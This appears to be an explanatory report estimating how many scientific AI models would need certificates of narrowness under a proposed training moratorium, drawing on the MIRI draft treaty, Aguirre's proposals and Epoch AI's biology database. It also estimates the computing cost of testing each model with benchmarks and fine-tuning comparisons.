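# The cost and throughput of certifying scientific AI models as narrow under a training moratorium

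## What a narrow exemption is and what a certificate requires

A training moratorium is a proposed ban on training AI models above a certain size. Its supporters want to stop developers from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. A narrow exemption is a rule that lets a developer train or use a model despite the moratorium because the model works in only one field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, forecasting the weather or estimating the properties of a material. A certificate is a decision, based on tests and documents, that a model qualifies for the exemption. The organisation that makes this decision (international, national or an accredited private tester) is the certifying body.

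No country runs such a system, so any estimate of the computing, expert labour and time it would need has to start from draft treaties and stated assumptions. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and the commentary describes many of the draft's numbers as guesses.

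### Why a limit on computing catches scientific models

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do. Nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computing instead. They measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A moratorium of this kind needs exemptions because the limit applies regardless of subject matter. A run of 10^23 FLOP on protein sequences falls under the same rule as a run of the same size on text from the internet.

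The draft sets two main thresholds, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues kept in the conference version of July 2026. A developer needs no approval below 10^22 FLOP, needs approval and must accept monitoring from 10^22 to 10^24, and may not train above 10^24. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the draft's reference chip, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years, on the optimistic assumption that they run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. A well-equipped university laboratory could therefore reach the range that requires monitoring.

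A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had released many of them openly. States could not stop people from using those models, but they could stop large modifications. The limit affects scientific laboratories because they can build a chemistry model by fine-tuning an existing general model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

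The head of the agreement's technical agency can change these thresholds immediately if delay poses a security risk, but after thirty days the change needs approval from the member states that govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Their draft restricts research on better training methods to stop that trend. If the restriction only partly worked, the thresholds would have to fall, and more scientific models would need approval.

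### Disclosure, approval and carve-outs

Under Article IV(2), a state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to the agency, the Coalition Technical Body, before the run starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff examine the data under supervision, with their access logged, and may deny the run if the developer lets them see too little. Inspectors at the training site, representing the United States and China, must then approve the run in writing, and either side can withhold approval or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on the agency's whitelist. During training, the agency can ask for saved copies of the model, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

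Article IV(4) is the nearest thing in the draft to a narrow exemption. It lets the agency authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for anything else its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out allows a training run above 10^24 FLOP to go ahead under the agency's oversight, and creates a presumption of approval for runs between the lower threshold and 10^24 FLOP. Each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto a carve-out.

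The clause exempts activities that an official deems safe, without testing whether a model is narrow. "Medical technology" could cover both a program that classifies tumours and a general chatbot that answers doctors' questions. The whitelist also still applies, so a narrow protein model could fail solely because its architecture is novel. Article VIII comes closer to defining narrowness. It lets researchers work on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". But the article governs research, and it gives no way to measure whether a model has such capabilities.

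Article XIII, which covers model evaluation, lets the agency require tests of any model produced by a declared training run. Its own officials carry out the tests, and the agency uses the results to judge whether the thresholds and research restrictions need revising. No provision ties a test result to an exemption. Inspectors decide on exemptions before training, based on documents. A certificate of narrowness would have to connect that decision to the results of tests done after training.

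### Stricter and more lenient proposals

Other proposals set different compute thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals and found suggested starting points for regulation between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed regulation from 10^21 FLOP and a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with no exemption for narrow models. Under Miotti's treaty, states could add rules specific to a model's field, but those rules could not lift the ban.

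Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is far more lenient. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), he argues for closing off artificial general intelligence and superintelligence while building other kinds of AI. He too wants a hard cap on computing, because he considers computing much easier to control than the capabilities of complex software. In the essay's *Appendixes*, he sets the cap at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's upper threshold, and classifies models below it by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model is strong in generality if it has a wide scope of application, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. One of his examples of a model strong in intelligence but not in generality is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.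 A model strong in just one of the three properties faces no requirement before training, but before deployment it might need a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

Aguirre also defines "narrow" directly, as having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks for which the developer specifically designed and trained the system. Under his liability rule, developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm without proof of fault, unless they showed an agency or accredited auditor that their model was narrow. A developer that failed to show this would lose legal protection, whereas under the MIRI draft a refusal stops the training run. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he justifies this leniency by arguing that capable but narrow systems are among the least problematic and already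 outperform people at their particular tasks. He concedes that medical progress would be slower without general AI and calls this a real cost.

Miotti's treaty would bar anyone from training a protein model that needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre's scheme would let its developer start without asking anyone. The MIRI draft falls between the two. It is the only one under which an official must decide whether this particular model deserves an exception, so it requires the most certification work. Neither treaty draft sets a budget for that work, and neither do Aguirre's appendices. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council adopts the agency's budget and the Council's members pay for it, but the draft specifies no amount.

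### One protein model from application to decision

None of these proposals describes how a certifying body would decide whether to certify an individual model. The procedure below is therefore an assumption, based on the MIRI draft's provisions where they exist.

Suppose a university group wants to train a model that predicts how mutations affect a protein's stability, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It submits its code, its data, its FLOP estimate and a statement of the model's intended tasks. These documents can provide substantial evidence that the model is narrow. If the data consist of amino-acid sequences and measured structures, and the model can take in and produce nothing else, it has no opportunity to learn English or programming. If the group started from an existing language model, the documents would instead be evidence against narrowness, because the older model's general abilities may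 survive fine-tuning.

The inspectors can permit the training run on this evidence, but they can certify the model only after testing it once training is finished. A group could therefore use its whole computing budget on a model that fails the tests.

The certifying body next chooses the tests. Some check that the model does what the application claims, and others look for ability outside its field. For the second kind, testers can follow Aguirre's account of generality and try the model on a range of subjects, on tasks absent from its training, and on new tasks that they teach it. Testers cannot give an English-language test to a protein model that accepts only the letters of amino acids, so they must either rely on the documents or attach a text interface themselves.

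Attaching one would be a form of elicitation, which means using prompting, added tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it so, and applying the same standard to narrowness would require testers to try to broaden the model. They could fine-tune the protein model on computer code, do the same to an untrained network of identical design, and compare their progress. If the protein model learns no faster, its original training didn't help it learn programming. The certifying body would have to limit this effort in advance, because enough further training turns any large network into a different model. Much of the cost of a certificate depends on where that limit is set.

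The body's officials then run the tests at their own facilities or on a monitored cluster, as Article XIII provides. The computing they use can be measured in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is the use of one H100 chip for one hour. Someone must then judge the results, which are unlikely to be clear-cut. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's results considerably, and they quote the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet be used to certify that a system is safe. Certifying narrowness is similarly difficult, because testers have to show that a model lacks an ability and cannot try every task.

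If the inspectors refuse a training run, the university group cannot appeal under the MIRI draft. Article XI covers disputes between states, so the group's government would have to take up the case. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but the inspectors have no deadline for deciding on a training run.

A certificate may need renewal when the model changes. Under Article IV(2), the agency approves a set of small modifications in advance, but only for the period of training. A later round of fine-tuning counts as a new run, and below 10^22 FLOP it needs no approval. The group could therefore add a text interface to its certified protein model at little expense without telling anyone. Aguirre's accounting is stricter because he adds the compute used for the original model to that used for fine-tuning, so a derived model never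 counts as smaller than its parent. A certifying body using the MIRI thresholds would need its own rule, perhaps requiring new tests whenever a developer adds a new type of data, a new kind of input or output, or access to outside tools.

### False passes and false refusals

The procedure can produce a false pass, which certifies a model that is not narrow, or a false refusal, which denies a certificate to a model that is. The developer may gain from a false pass, while the risk falls on everyone, including people in countries that had no part in the decision. After a false refusal, the developer loses its work, and scientists and patients lose whatever the model would have given them. Those losses are hard to see, since nobody can point to the drug that a refused model would have helped to find. Inspectors can expect blame for a false pass but rarely for a false refusal, which pushes cautious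 ones towards refusing.

Even good tests can produce many mistaken refusals when most applicants are honest. Take 1,000 applications, purely for illustration, of which 20 are for models that are not narrow. Let the test sensitivity, the probability that the tests identify a non-narrow model when it is tested, be 90%, and let the tests wrongly fail 5% of narrow models. Then:

- non-narrow models refused: 20 × 0.90 = 18, which leaves 2 false passes;
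- narrow models refused: 980 × 0.05 = 49.

Of the 67 refusals, 49 (nearly three in four) are mistaken. More elicitation might catch one of the two false passes, but it would not reduce the number of mistaken refusals unless the testers also became better at recognising narrow models.

Who bears the burden of proof determines how doubtful cases are decided. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, with the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. If developers similarly had to prove that a model is narrow, unresolved cases would be refused, whereas they would pass if policymakers had to prove the opposite. The MIRI draft comes closer to putting the burden on developers, since either inspector can block a run by withholding approval, although a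 carve-out's presumption of approval would shift some of that burden away from them.

### Narrow does not mean harmless

A narrow exemption depends on whether a model is narrow, which is a separate question from whether someone could misuse it. A model that only designs proteins may still help somebody design a toxin, and a small chatbot can be broad but nearly harmless. Exempting models on this basis fits the purpose of the moratorium, because Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly out of fear that AI will escape human control. They treat misuse as a further danger that humanity could probably survive. Keep the Future Human makes the same distinction by contrasting a chainsaw, a tool that can still hurt people, with a pet tiger. A regulator worried about toxins would need different experts to conduct a second review of a protein model that had already been certified as narrow.

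Existing tests mostly address misuse and other dangers. The dangerous capabilities that Scholefield and colleagues list include cyber-offence, manipulation and the acquisition of weapons, and large AI companies report testing their general models for some of them. Only a few of the listed items, such as long-horizon planning and AI development, bear on generality. According to the same review, Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology falls far short of helping a novice build a weapon. Neither result shows how many other fields the model can work in. The available figures for the cost of testing come largely from evaluations of this kind, so estimates for a narrowness test have to rely on the cost of tests designed to measure something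 else.

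## How many scientific models would need a certificate

No country keeps a register of scientific AI models, so nobody knows how many developers would apply for a narrow exemption each year. The most thorough count covers only biology. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in February 2026, includes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. An estimate for all of science can start from that database but must assume the numbers for other fields.

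### The biology database

Epoch AI's staff found about 34,000 papers by searching two large indexes of academic papers, SemanticScholar and OpenAlex, and a chemistry preprint server, ChemRxiv. A language model, GPT-5-mini, screened the titles and abstracts for papers that described training a relevant model, and doubtful cases got a second screening based on the full text. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then extracted the details of each AI model from the remaining papers. Researchers fully reviewed only the 72 entries for models they had designated "notable" because of their citations, users, developers or journal of publication. The details in the other 1,124 entries come from Gemini's extraction, with a manual check only of any reported safeguards.

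The count could be too high or too low, because the screening may have let in some papers that don't belong and dropped others that do. The staff also left out about 165 papers because they would have had to buy each one.

The database covers only part of biology. It was commissioned by Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, and its nine categories centre on tools for designing or predicting biological molecules and organisms. Protein engineering and the design of small molecules, such as drugs, make up about half of the entries. Genetic modification and a mixed group of general-purpose models account for 13% each. The remaining quarter covers viral vectors, vaccines and the immune system, pathogens, and two kinds of research agent. Epoch AI told its language model to leave out programs that interpret sequencing data or protein measurements but have no design purpose. A moratorium would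 cover those programs too, so a certifying body would receive applications for models that the database omits.

Universities built the vast majority of the models, although companies account for a much larger share of the 72 notable ones. A typical applicant would therefore be a research group with no compliance department. Most of the entries come from developers in the United States and China. Of the 865 models for which Epoch AI had data on organisations, 249 (29%) came from cross-border collaborations. An international agreement would need a rule on which government reports such a training run.

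### From the database to a yearly rate

Epoch AI doesn't give an end date for its search, but it recorded citation counts as of 2 February 2026, and its *Publications* list dates the report to 20 February. If collection ran from the start of September 2024 to the end of January 2026, it covered 17 months, which gives 1,196 ÷ 17 × 12 ≈ 840 models a year. If it stopped two months earlier, the rate was about 960 a year.

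Some of these entries could never qualify as narrow because they are frontier language models, the largest general-purpose systems, such as GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's text doesn't say how many there are, but its figures on safeguards suggest about 22. About 3.2% of all the models, or 38, have documented safeguards; the share is 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among the rest. Those percentages fit if 21 of 22 frontier language models and 17 of the other 1,174 models have safeguards.

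Research agents should come out too. Most of them wrap an existing language model in biological instructions and tools. Many involve no training at all, so there would be no training run to exempt, and the language model underneath is general. Their number is harder to pin down. The four largest categories make up about 76% of the database, so agents can't exceed the remaining 24%, or about 290 entries, and they share that remainder with vaccines, viral vectors and pathogens. An assumption of 120 agents leaves:

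- 1,196 − 22 − 120 = 1,054 models over 17 months;
- 1,054 ÷ 17 × 12 ≈ 740 models a year.

The rate falls to about 620 with 290 agents and a 17-month search, and rises to about 940 with no agents and a 15-month search. The calculations below use 750 a year, with a range from 600 to 950.

This rate depends on how thoroughly Epoch AI searched as well as how many models biologists built. According to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, an earlier dataset, which staff compiled mainly through a literature review, held 368 models from all years as of June 2025. The automated search found more than three times as many from 17 months alone. RAND, an American research organisation, separately counted 1,131 biological tools, so the newer figure is at least not an outlier. A legal duty to apply would probably reveal more models than any search of published papers.

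### What counts as one model

The caseload also depends on whether each version of a model counts separately. For the 2026 biology database, Epoch AI gave a separate entry to each version that a paper officially names, so a small and a large version of the same design count as two. Its general database covers AI models in every field and held 3,545 entries in June 2026. There, when a family has several sizes or saved copies, Epoch AI prefers to list only the version that used the most computing, and adds the others if they are notable in their own right.

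A made-up example shows how far the rules can diverge. A laboratory trains a protein model in four sizes and saves ten copies, known as checkpoints, during each run. A year later it retrains all four on newer data, again saving ten checkpoints per run. Five other laboratories each fine-tune one of the models for their own purposes. A regulator could count:

- one model, if a certificate covers the whole family;
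- eight, if each of the laboratory's training runs counts;
- 13, if the fine-tuned copies count as well;
- 85, if every checkpoint counts too.

Retraining would be common because scientific data keep growing. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that between 2022 and 2023 the number of entries grew by 31% in GenBank (a DNA database), 20% in MGnify (a database of protein sequences from environmental samples), and 6.5% in the Protein Data Bank (a database of experimentally measured structures). A group that wanted its model to reflect the newest data would have a reason to apply for a new certificate every year or two.

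The MIRI draft regulates training runs, so ten checkpoints from one run need only one approval, and a certifying body could reasonably test only the final one. Separate sizes and retrained versions need separate runs. For the caseloads here, one model therefore means one named version, at one size, from one completed training run. A fine-tuned copy counts separately if its developer presents it as a distinct model, as developers did for about a fifth of the entries in the biology database.

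That definition leaves out models that laboratories fine-tune but never describe in a paper. Anyone can download an open protein model and adapt it in an afternoon on a small dataset, and no published count covers these adapted models. If the law required a certificate for each of them, the caseload could be many times larger than any figure below.

It is also unclear whether some fine-tuned models are scientific models. *Biological Sequence Models* describes Llama-molinst-protein-7b, a version of the general language model LLaMA-7B trained further on instructions about proteins. It performs a biological task but may well have kept much of its general ability. Galactica-120B, a larger language model trained mostly on text with some biological databases, is similarly hard to classify. Developers of such models could apply for certificates even if they had little chance of getting them, and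 the certifying body would have to process the applications.

### Other sciences, and models inside companies

No database comparable to the biology one exists for weather, materials, chemistry outside drug design, physics or medical imaging. The only evidence on the relative size of these fields comes from datasets that cover all of AI. In *70 Years of AI*, a personal analysis of one such dataset, language models account for 47% of the entries, biology for 12% and vision for 11%. If those shares don't overlap, all other fields together make up 30%, two and a half times biology's share. That 30% must include the remaining sciences, but it also includes models unrelated to science, such as game-playing programs.

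The dataset probably doesn't cover all fields equally well, so two and a half may not be an upper limit. Epoch AI received grants to look specifically for biology models, but weather and materials models have had no dedicated search. Epoch AI warns that its general database is likely to cover specialised fields less well than language and vision. Medical imaging models are also hard to classify, because a model that finds tumours in scans may count as vision, medicine or both.

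The multiplier therefore has to be assumed. The low case assumes that the other sciences together produce as many models as biology, the central case twice as many, and the high case seven times as many. The high figure is roughly what would follow if all of the remaining 30% were scientific and two-thirds of the models in those fields had gone uncounted. None of these numbers comes from a survey. The best way to improve the estimate would be to search weather, materials and imaging papers as Epoch AI did for biology.

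Companies' private models are a second gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms develop in-house. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of AI in biology by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives examples. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, which design drugs with AI, don't offer outsiders access to their latest models. Boltz, which develops widely used open models of protein structure, has agreed to train models on the drug company Pfizer's private data. NTI sees proprietary data as an increasingly important source of advantage, so the share of models that never appear in a paper may be growing. The review doesn't count private models, and a large drug company could plausibly have anywhere from a handful to several hundred.

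To allow for private models, papers that the search missed and biology outside Epoch AI's nine categories, the estimate multiplies the biology rate by 1 in the low case, 1.3 in the central case and 2 in the high case. The totals for all sciences are then:

- low: 600 × 1 × 2 = 1,200 models a year;
- central: 750 × 1.3 × 3 ≈ 3,000 models a year;
- high: 950 × 2 × 8 ≈ 15,000 models a year.

The last factor in each line counts biology once and adds the other sciences.

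### Where scientific models fall on the compute scale

Most of these models are small. Epoch AI reports training compute for only a small subset of the 1,196 biology models, with values from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Coverage was better in the older dataset, which had estimates for 147 of 368 models. Estimates are missing partly because biologists use many different network designs, and the usual shortcut for estimating compute works best on transformers.

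The shortcut is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Tokens are the pieces of data it processes in training, such as single amino acids, and a token counts each time the network processes it. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how that parameter should change.

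Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has 40 billion parameters, and the online catalogue BioAtlas gives its training data as 9.3 trillion base pairs. If each base pair is one token, then:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This would put Evo 2 above the MIRI draft's upper threshold, but only by a thin margin. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in either direction even in its most confident estimates, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24. A certifying body's estimate would be more accurate because the developer would have to hand over its code and data.

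xTrimoPGLM-100B, an older protein model from researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The same rule puts its training compute at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

The formula doesn't fit AlphaFold 3 well, so its compute has to be estimated by a rougher comparison. Epoch AI analysed how fast biology models were growing and found that the leading protein language models, which learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text, used about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models such as AlphaFold. If the leading protein language models reach about 10^24 FLOP, AlphaFold 3 probably used between 10^22 and 10^23. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, is one of the large sequence models, which suggests a figure near 10^24.

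Epoch AI's biology databases don't cover weather or materials, so the estimates for those fields are based on two hypothetical training runs. A second method from the same documentation estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, and large training runs typically achieve 30% of the peak. At that rate, a weather model trained on 32 H100s for four weeks would use about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and a materials model trained on eight H100s for one week would use about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

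| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT (DNA) | 1.1 × 10^20 | Epoch AI's estimate | No approval needed |
| Materials model | 1.5 × 10^21 | Hypothetical run | No approval needed |
| ESM2-15B (proteins) | 10^22 or more | Epoch AI's estimate | Approval and monitoring |
| Weather model | 2 × 10^22 | Hypothetical run | Approval and monitoring |
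| AlphaFold 3 | Probably 10^22 to 10^23 | Comparison with protein language models | Approval and monitoring |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch AI's estimate | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 (proteins) | Probably near 10^24 | Comparison with similar models | Close to the ban |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.2 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | Banned without a carve-out |

### How many models exceed each threshold

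*Biological Sequence Models* shows most clearly how the choice of threshold changes the count. Its underlying dataset held nearly 100 models, with compute estimates for 46 of them between 2018 and 2023. More than a dozen used at least 10^22 FLOP. The report names only one model trained primarily on biological sequences that exceeded 10^23, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which stayed below 10^24. Lowering the threshold from 10^23 to 10^22 would therefore catch about a dozen times as many models.

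A dozen out of 100 overstates the share in science as a whole, because the dataset favoured well-known models, which tend to be large. Most models in the 2026 database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. By the formula above, a model with one billion parameters would need about 1.7 trillion training tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP, more than xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained on. Very few biology projects have that much data, or a reason to repeat a smaller dataset enough times to reach that total.

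The central estimate is 30 models a year, which assumes that 4% of the 750 annual biology models exceed 10^22. As a rough check, if the 72 notable models include all 22 frontier language models, the other 50 amount to about 35 a year. The number of large models is unlikely to be much higher than that, because large training runs tend to attract attention, and it could be lower, because some notable models are small. The low case is 10 a year, and the high case is 75, or 10% of the total.

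There is even less data on the other sciences. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 models believed to exceed 10^23 FLOP, of which 198 were language models. The remaining 23, from all years up to October 2024, included image generators and game-playing programs as well as any large models of weather or materials. Protein models may be counted among the 198, because Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists protein-sequence prediction as a use of language models. Still, very large models outside language and biology are clearly rare. The estimate assumes that the other sciences add half as many models above 10^22 FLOP as biology in the low case, the same number in the central case and three times as many in the high case. This makes 15, 60 and 300 models a year.

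So few models would exceed 10^24 FLOP that individual projects determine the count. Epoch AI puts the top of the range for biology at around 10^24, and Evo 2 is the only model that the calculation above places beyond it. The low case is therefore one application a year. The central case of five consists of two biology models, one from another science, and two large language models that their developers present as scientific. One such language model is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute, but NTI describes it as a frontier model, and frontier models use around a hundred times as much compute as the largest biology-specific ones. The high case is 20.

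### Three yearly caseloads

| Models that need a certificate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scientific model | 1,200 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Those above 10^22 FLOP | 15 | 60 | 300 |
| Those above 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The rows overlap, so the 60 models above 10^22 FLOP include the five above 10^24. In the central case, exempting models below 10^22 FLOP removes 98% of the work. The low and high columns each combine assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction. They are judgements about what is plausible and have no statistical meaning.

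These figures describe what scientists have been building without a moratorium. If training runs grew, more models would exceed the thresholds. Compute for biological sequence models grew by a factor of eight to ten a year over the six years to 2023, but most of that growth came early. Villalobos and Atanasov, announcing an expansion of Epoch AI's biology dataset in 2025, reported rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown afterwards. In its comparison of protein language models with specialised ones, Epoch AI estimated that compute had recently grown 3.7 times a year for the leading protein language models and 2.2 times a year for the leading specialised models, with wide margins of error. Data seem to limit progress in biology more than compute does, which is a reason to expect the slower pace to last. The number of small models could rise faster, since NTI reports that AI coding agents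 have made it easier to build new biological tools.

A moratorium would also change which models people submit for certification. Some laboratories would keep their runs just below 10^22 FLOP to avoid the paperwork, which would shrink the middle row of the table. Companies that could no longer train general models would have an incentive to describe their next project as science. Their applications would enlarge the bottom row and would be the hardest to judge.

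The number of certificates also depends on how a regulator counts compute. Under Aguirre's accounting, which includes the compute of the original model, any fine-tuned copy of ESM2-15B would start above 10^22 FLOP, however little training it received. The biology database contains 58 models built on the ESM-2 family. Epoch AI doesn't break that total down by size, so it's unclear how many would exceed the threshold, but even a third of them would add about 14 cases a year.

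Lowering the thresholds to keep up with better training methods would change the caseload most. If training methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the lower threshold would have to fall from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP in about two years. In the older biology dataset, a tenfold reduction in the threshold brought in about twelve times as many models. A similar increase here would raise the central caseload estimate from 60 to roughly 700 models a year. The lower threshold would also cover the hypothetical materials model that one laboratory could train on eight chips in a week.

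## The computing cost of testing one model

Testing a scientific model would cost roughly $3,000 to $11,000 in computing at the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and between $9,000 and $80,000 at the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Both ranges are calculated from stated assumptions and exclude staff time for designing the tests and reading the results. The upper range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much elicitation a certificate would require.

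Testers could ask the model a fixed set of questions, give it tasks that take many steps, train it on new tasks, or fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't show at first. The fullest price list for such tests is *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the EvalEval Coalition, which collects test results in a shared format. The coalition prices an hour on an H100 at $2.50 and an hour on an A10, a smaller Nvidia chip, at $1.50. The calculations below use the same rates.

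### Question sets and agent tasks

Question sets are usually the cheapest tests per item because the model gives one short answer to each question. Running HELM, a collection of 42 such tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost them between $85 and $10,926 per model when they paid companies for access, and took 540 to 4,200 hours on a single AI chip per model when they ran the models themselves. Hugging Face estimates the total for 30 models at about $100,000.

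Agent tasks cost more per item because a single attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model works in a loop with software, called a scaffold, that lets it browse the web, run code or edit files. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of agent tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

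Hugging Face gives the same total and a second figure of $46,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that the $46,000 covers 242 runs on the same leaderboard, which had grown since Kapoor and colleagues published their paper. The second figure is therefore an updated total, not an independent reproduction as Hugging Face says. The median cost of testing one agent on eight of the nine benchmarks, about $800, is more useful to a certifying body.

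The price depends heavily on the scaffold and on what the model's owner charges. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, one agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% correctly. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A certifying body could avoid the owner's mark-up by running the model on its own chips, because the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted obliges states to hand over the final trained model on request.

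Testers would still have to choose a scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is, which could let a general model pass as narrow. Faulty tests can also make a model look stronger than it is, which could lead testers to refuse a narrow one. According to Hugging Face, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

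PaperBench is among the most expensive agent tests. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results from scratch, without the original code. They estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost $400, and that a second model could grade the attempt for $66. One full run then costs:

- attempts: 20 × $400 = $8,000;
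- grading: 20 × $66 = $1,320;
- total: $9,320.

Hugging Face rounds this to about $9,500. Renting the agents' A10 chips for 240 hours would add $360 and bring the total to $9,680, so the published figure is sound.

### Repeated runs

All these prices are for one pass through the tests, but a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In one τ-bench result that Hugging Face cites, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating every run on the agent leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

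A narrowness test needs repeats for a different reason. A company that buys an agent cares whether it succeeds every time, while a certifying body cares whether a supposedly narrow model can succeed at all. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10%, a single attempt reveals the ability 10% of the time and eight attempts reveal it 57% of the time. Running the eight agent benchmarks eight times would cost about 8 × $800 = $6,400 and make a false pass much less likely. This scoring method works only when a model can't guess the answer. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time.

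### Tests that train the model

In some fields, running a benchmark means training a network. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe et al., 2024) contains 15 terabytes of physics simulations in 16 datasets, from sound waves in a maze to the gas left after two neutron stars merge. A network takes four successive snapshots of a simulation and predicts the next. Physicists want such networks as fast substitutes for slow simulations. A network's score is its error relative to the natural variation in the data, so a perfect network scores 0 and one that always predicts the average scores 1.

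To score a new network design, testers must train it separately on each dataset. Ohana and colleagues tried four standard designs and allowed each training run 12 hours on one H100. Hugging Face adds that the protocol repeats each run with five learning rates, a setting that controls how far each training step changes the network. The cost for one design is:

5 learning rates × 16 datasets × 12 hours = 960 H100-hours ≈ $2,400

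Testing all four designs together takes 3,840 H100-hours, or $9,600. The published results cover 17 experiments, one more than the number of datasets. Running all 17 would raise the figure for one design to 1,020 H100-hours. Testers who used only one learning rate would need 192 H100-hours.

The Well helps estimate how much computing a narrowness test would need, but it can't show whether a model is narrow. A design that did well on all 16 datasets could still be useless outside physics, and a general chatbot might be unable to take in a grid of pressures and velocities. The Well also measures what a design can learn from scratch, whereas a certifying body needs to know what a particular trained model can already do or could quickly learn. A narrowness test for a model without language would still involve similar work, with many short training runs on different kinds of data.

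### Models without language

A model without language can't take HELM, GAIA, τ-bench or PaperBench. Nor can it take three benchmarks in which an agent has to write code that trains some other model:

- MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 A10-hours and costs about $5,500 per run.
- RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours.
- ResearchGym, a set of five research projects, takes about 360 hours on one chip.

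Of the 16 entries in Hugging Face's price list, only the two for The Well apply to models without language.

A certifying body would have to build substitutes. It could extend the fine-tuning comparison between a trained model and an untrained copy from computer code to many unrelated subjects, such as English text or musical scores rewritten in the model's own alphabet. Suppose the body used ten subjects, allowed 12 H100-hours per training run as in The Well, and repeated each run three times to reduce the effect of chance:

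10 subjects × 2 starting points × 3 repeats × 12 hours = 720 H100-hours ≈ $1,800

This is close enough to The Well's 960 H100-hours that the higher figure can stand for the price of a suite without language.

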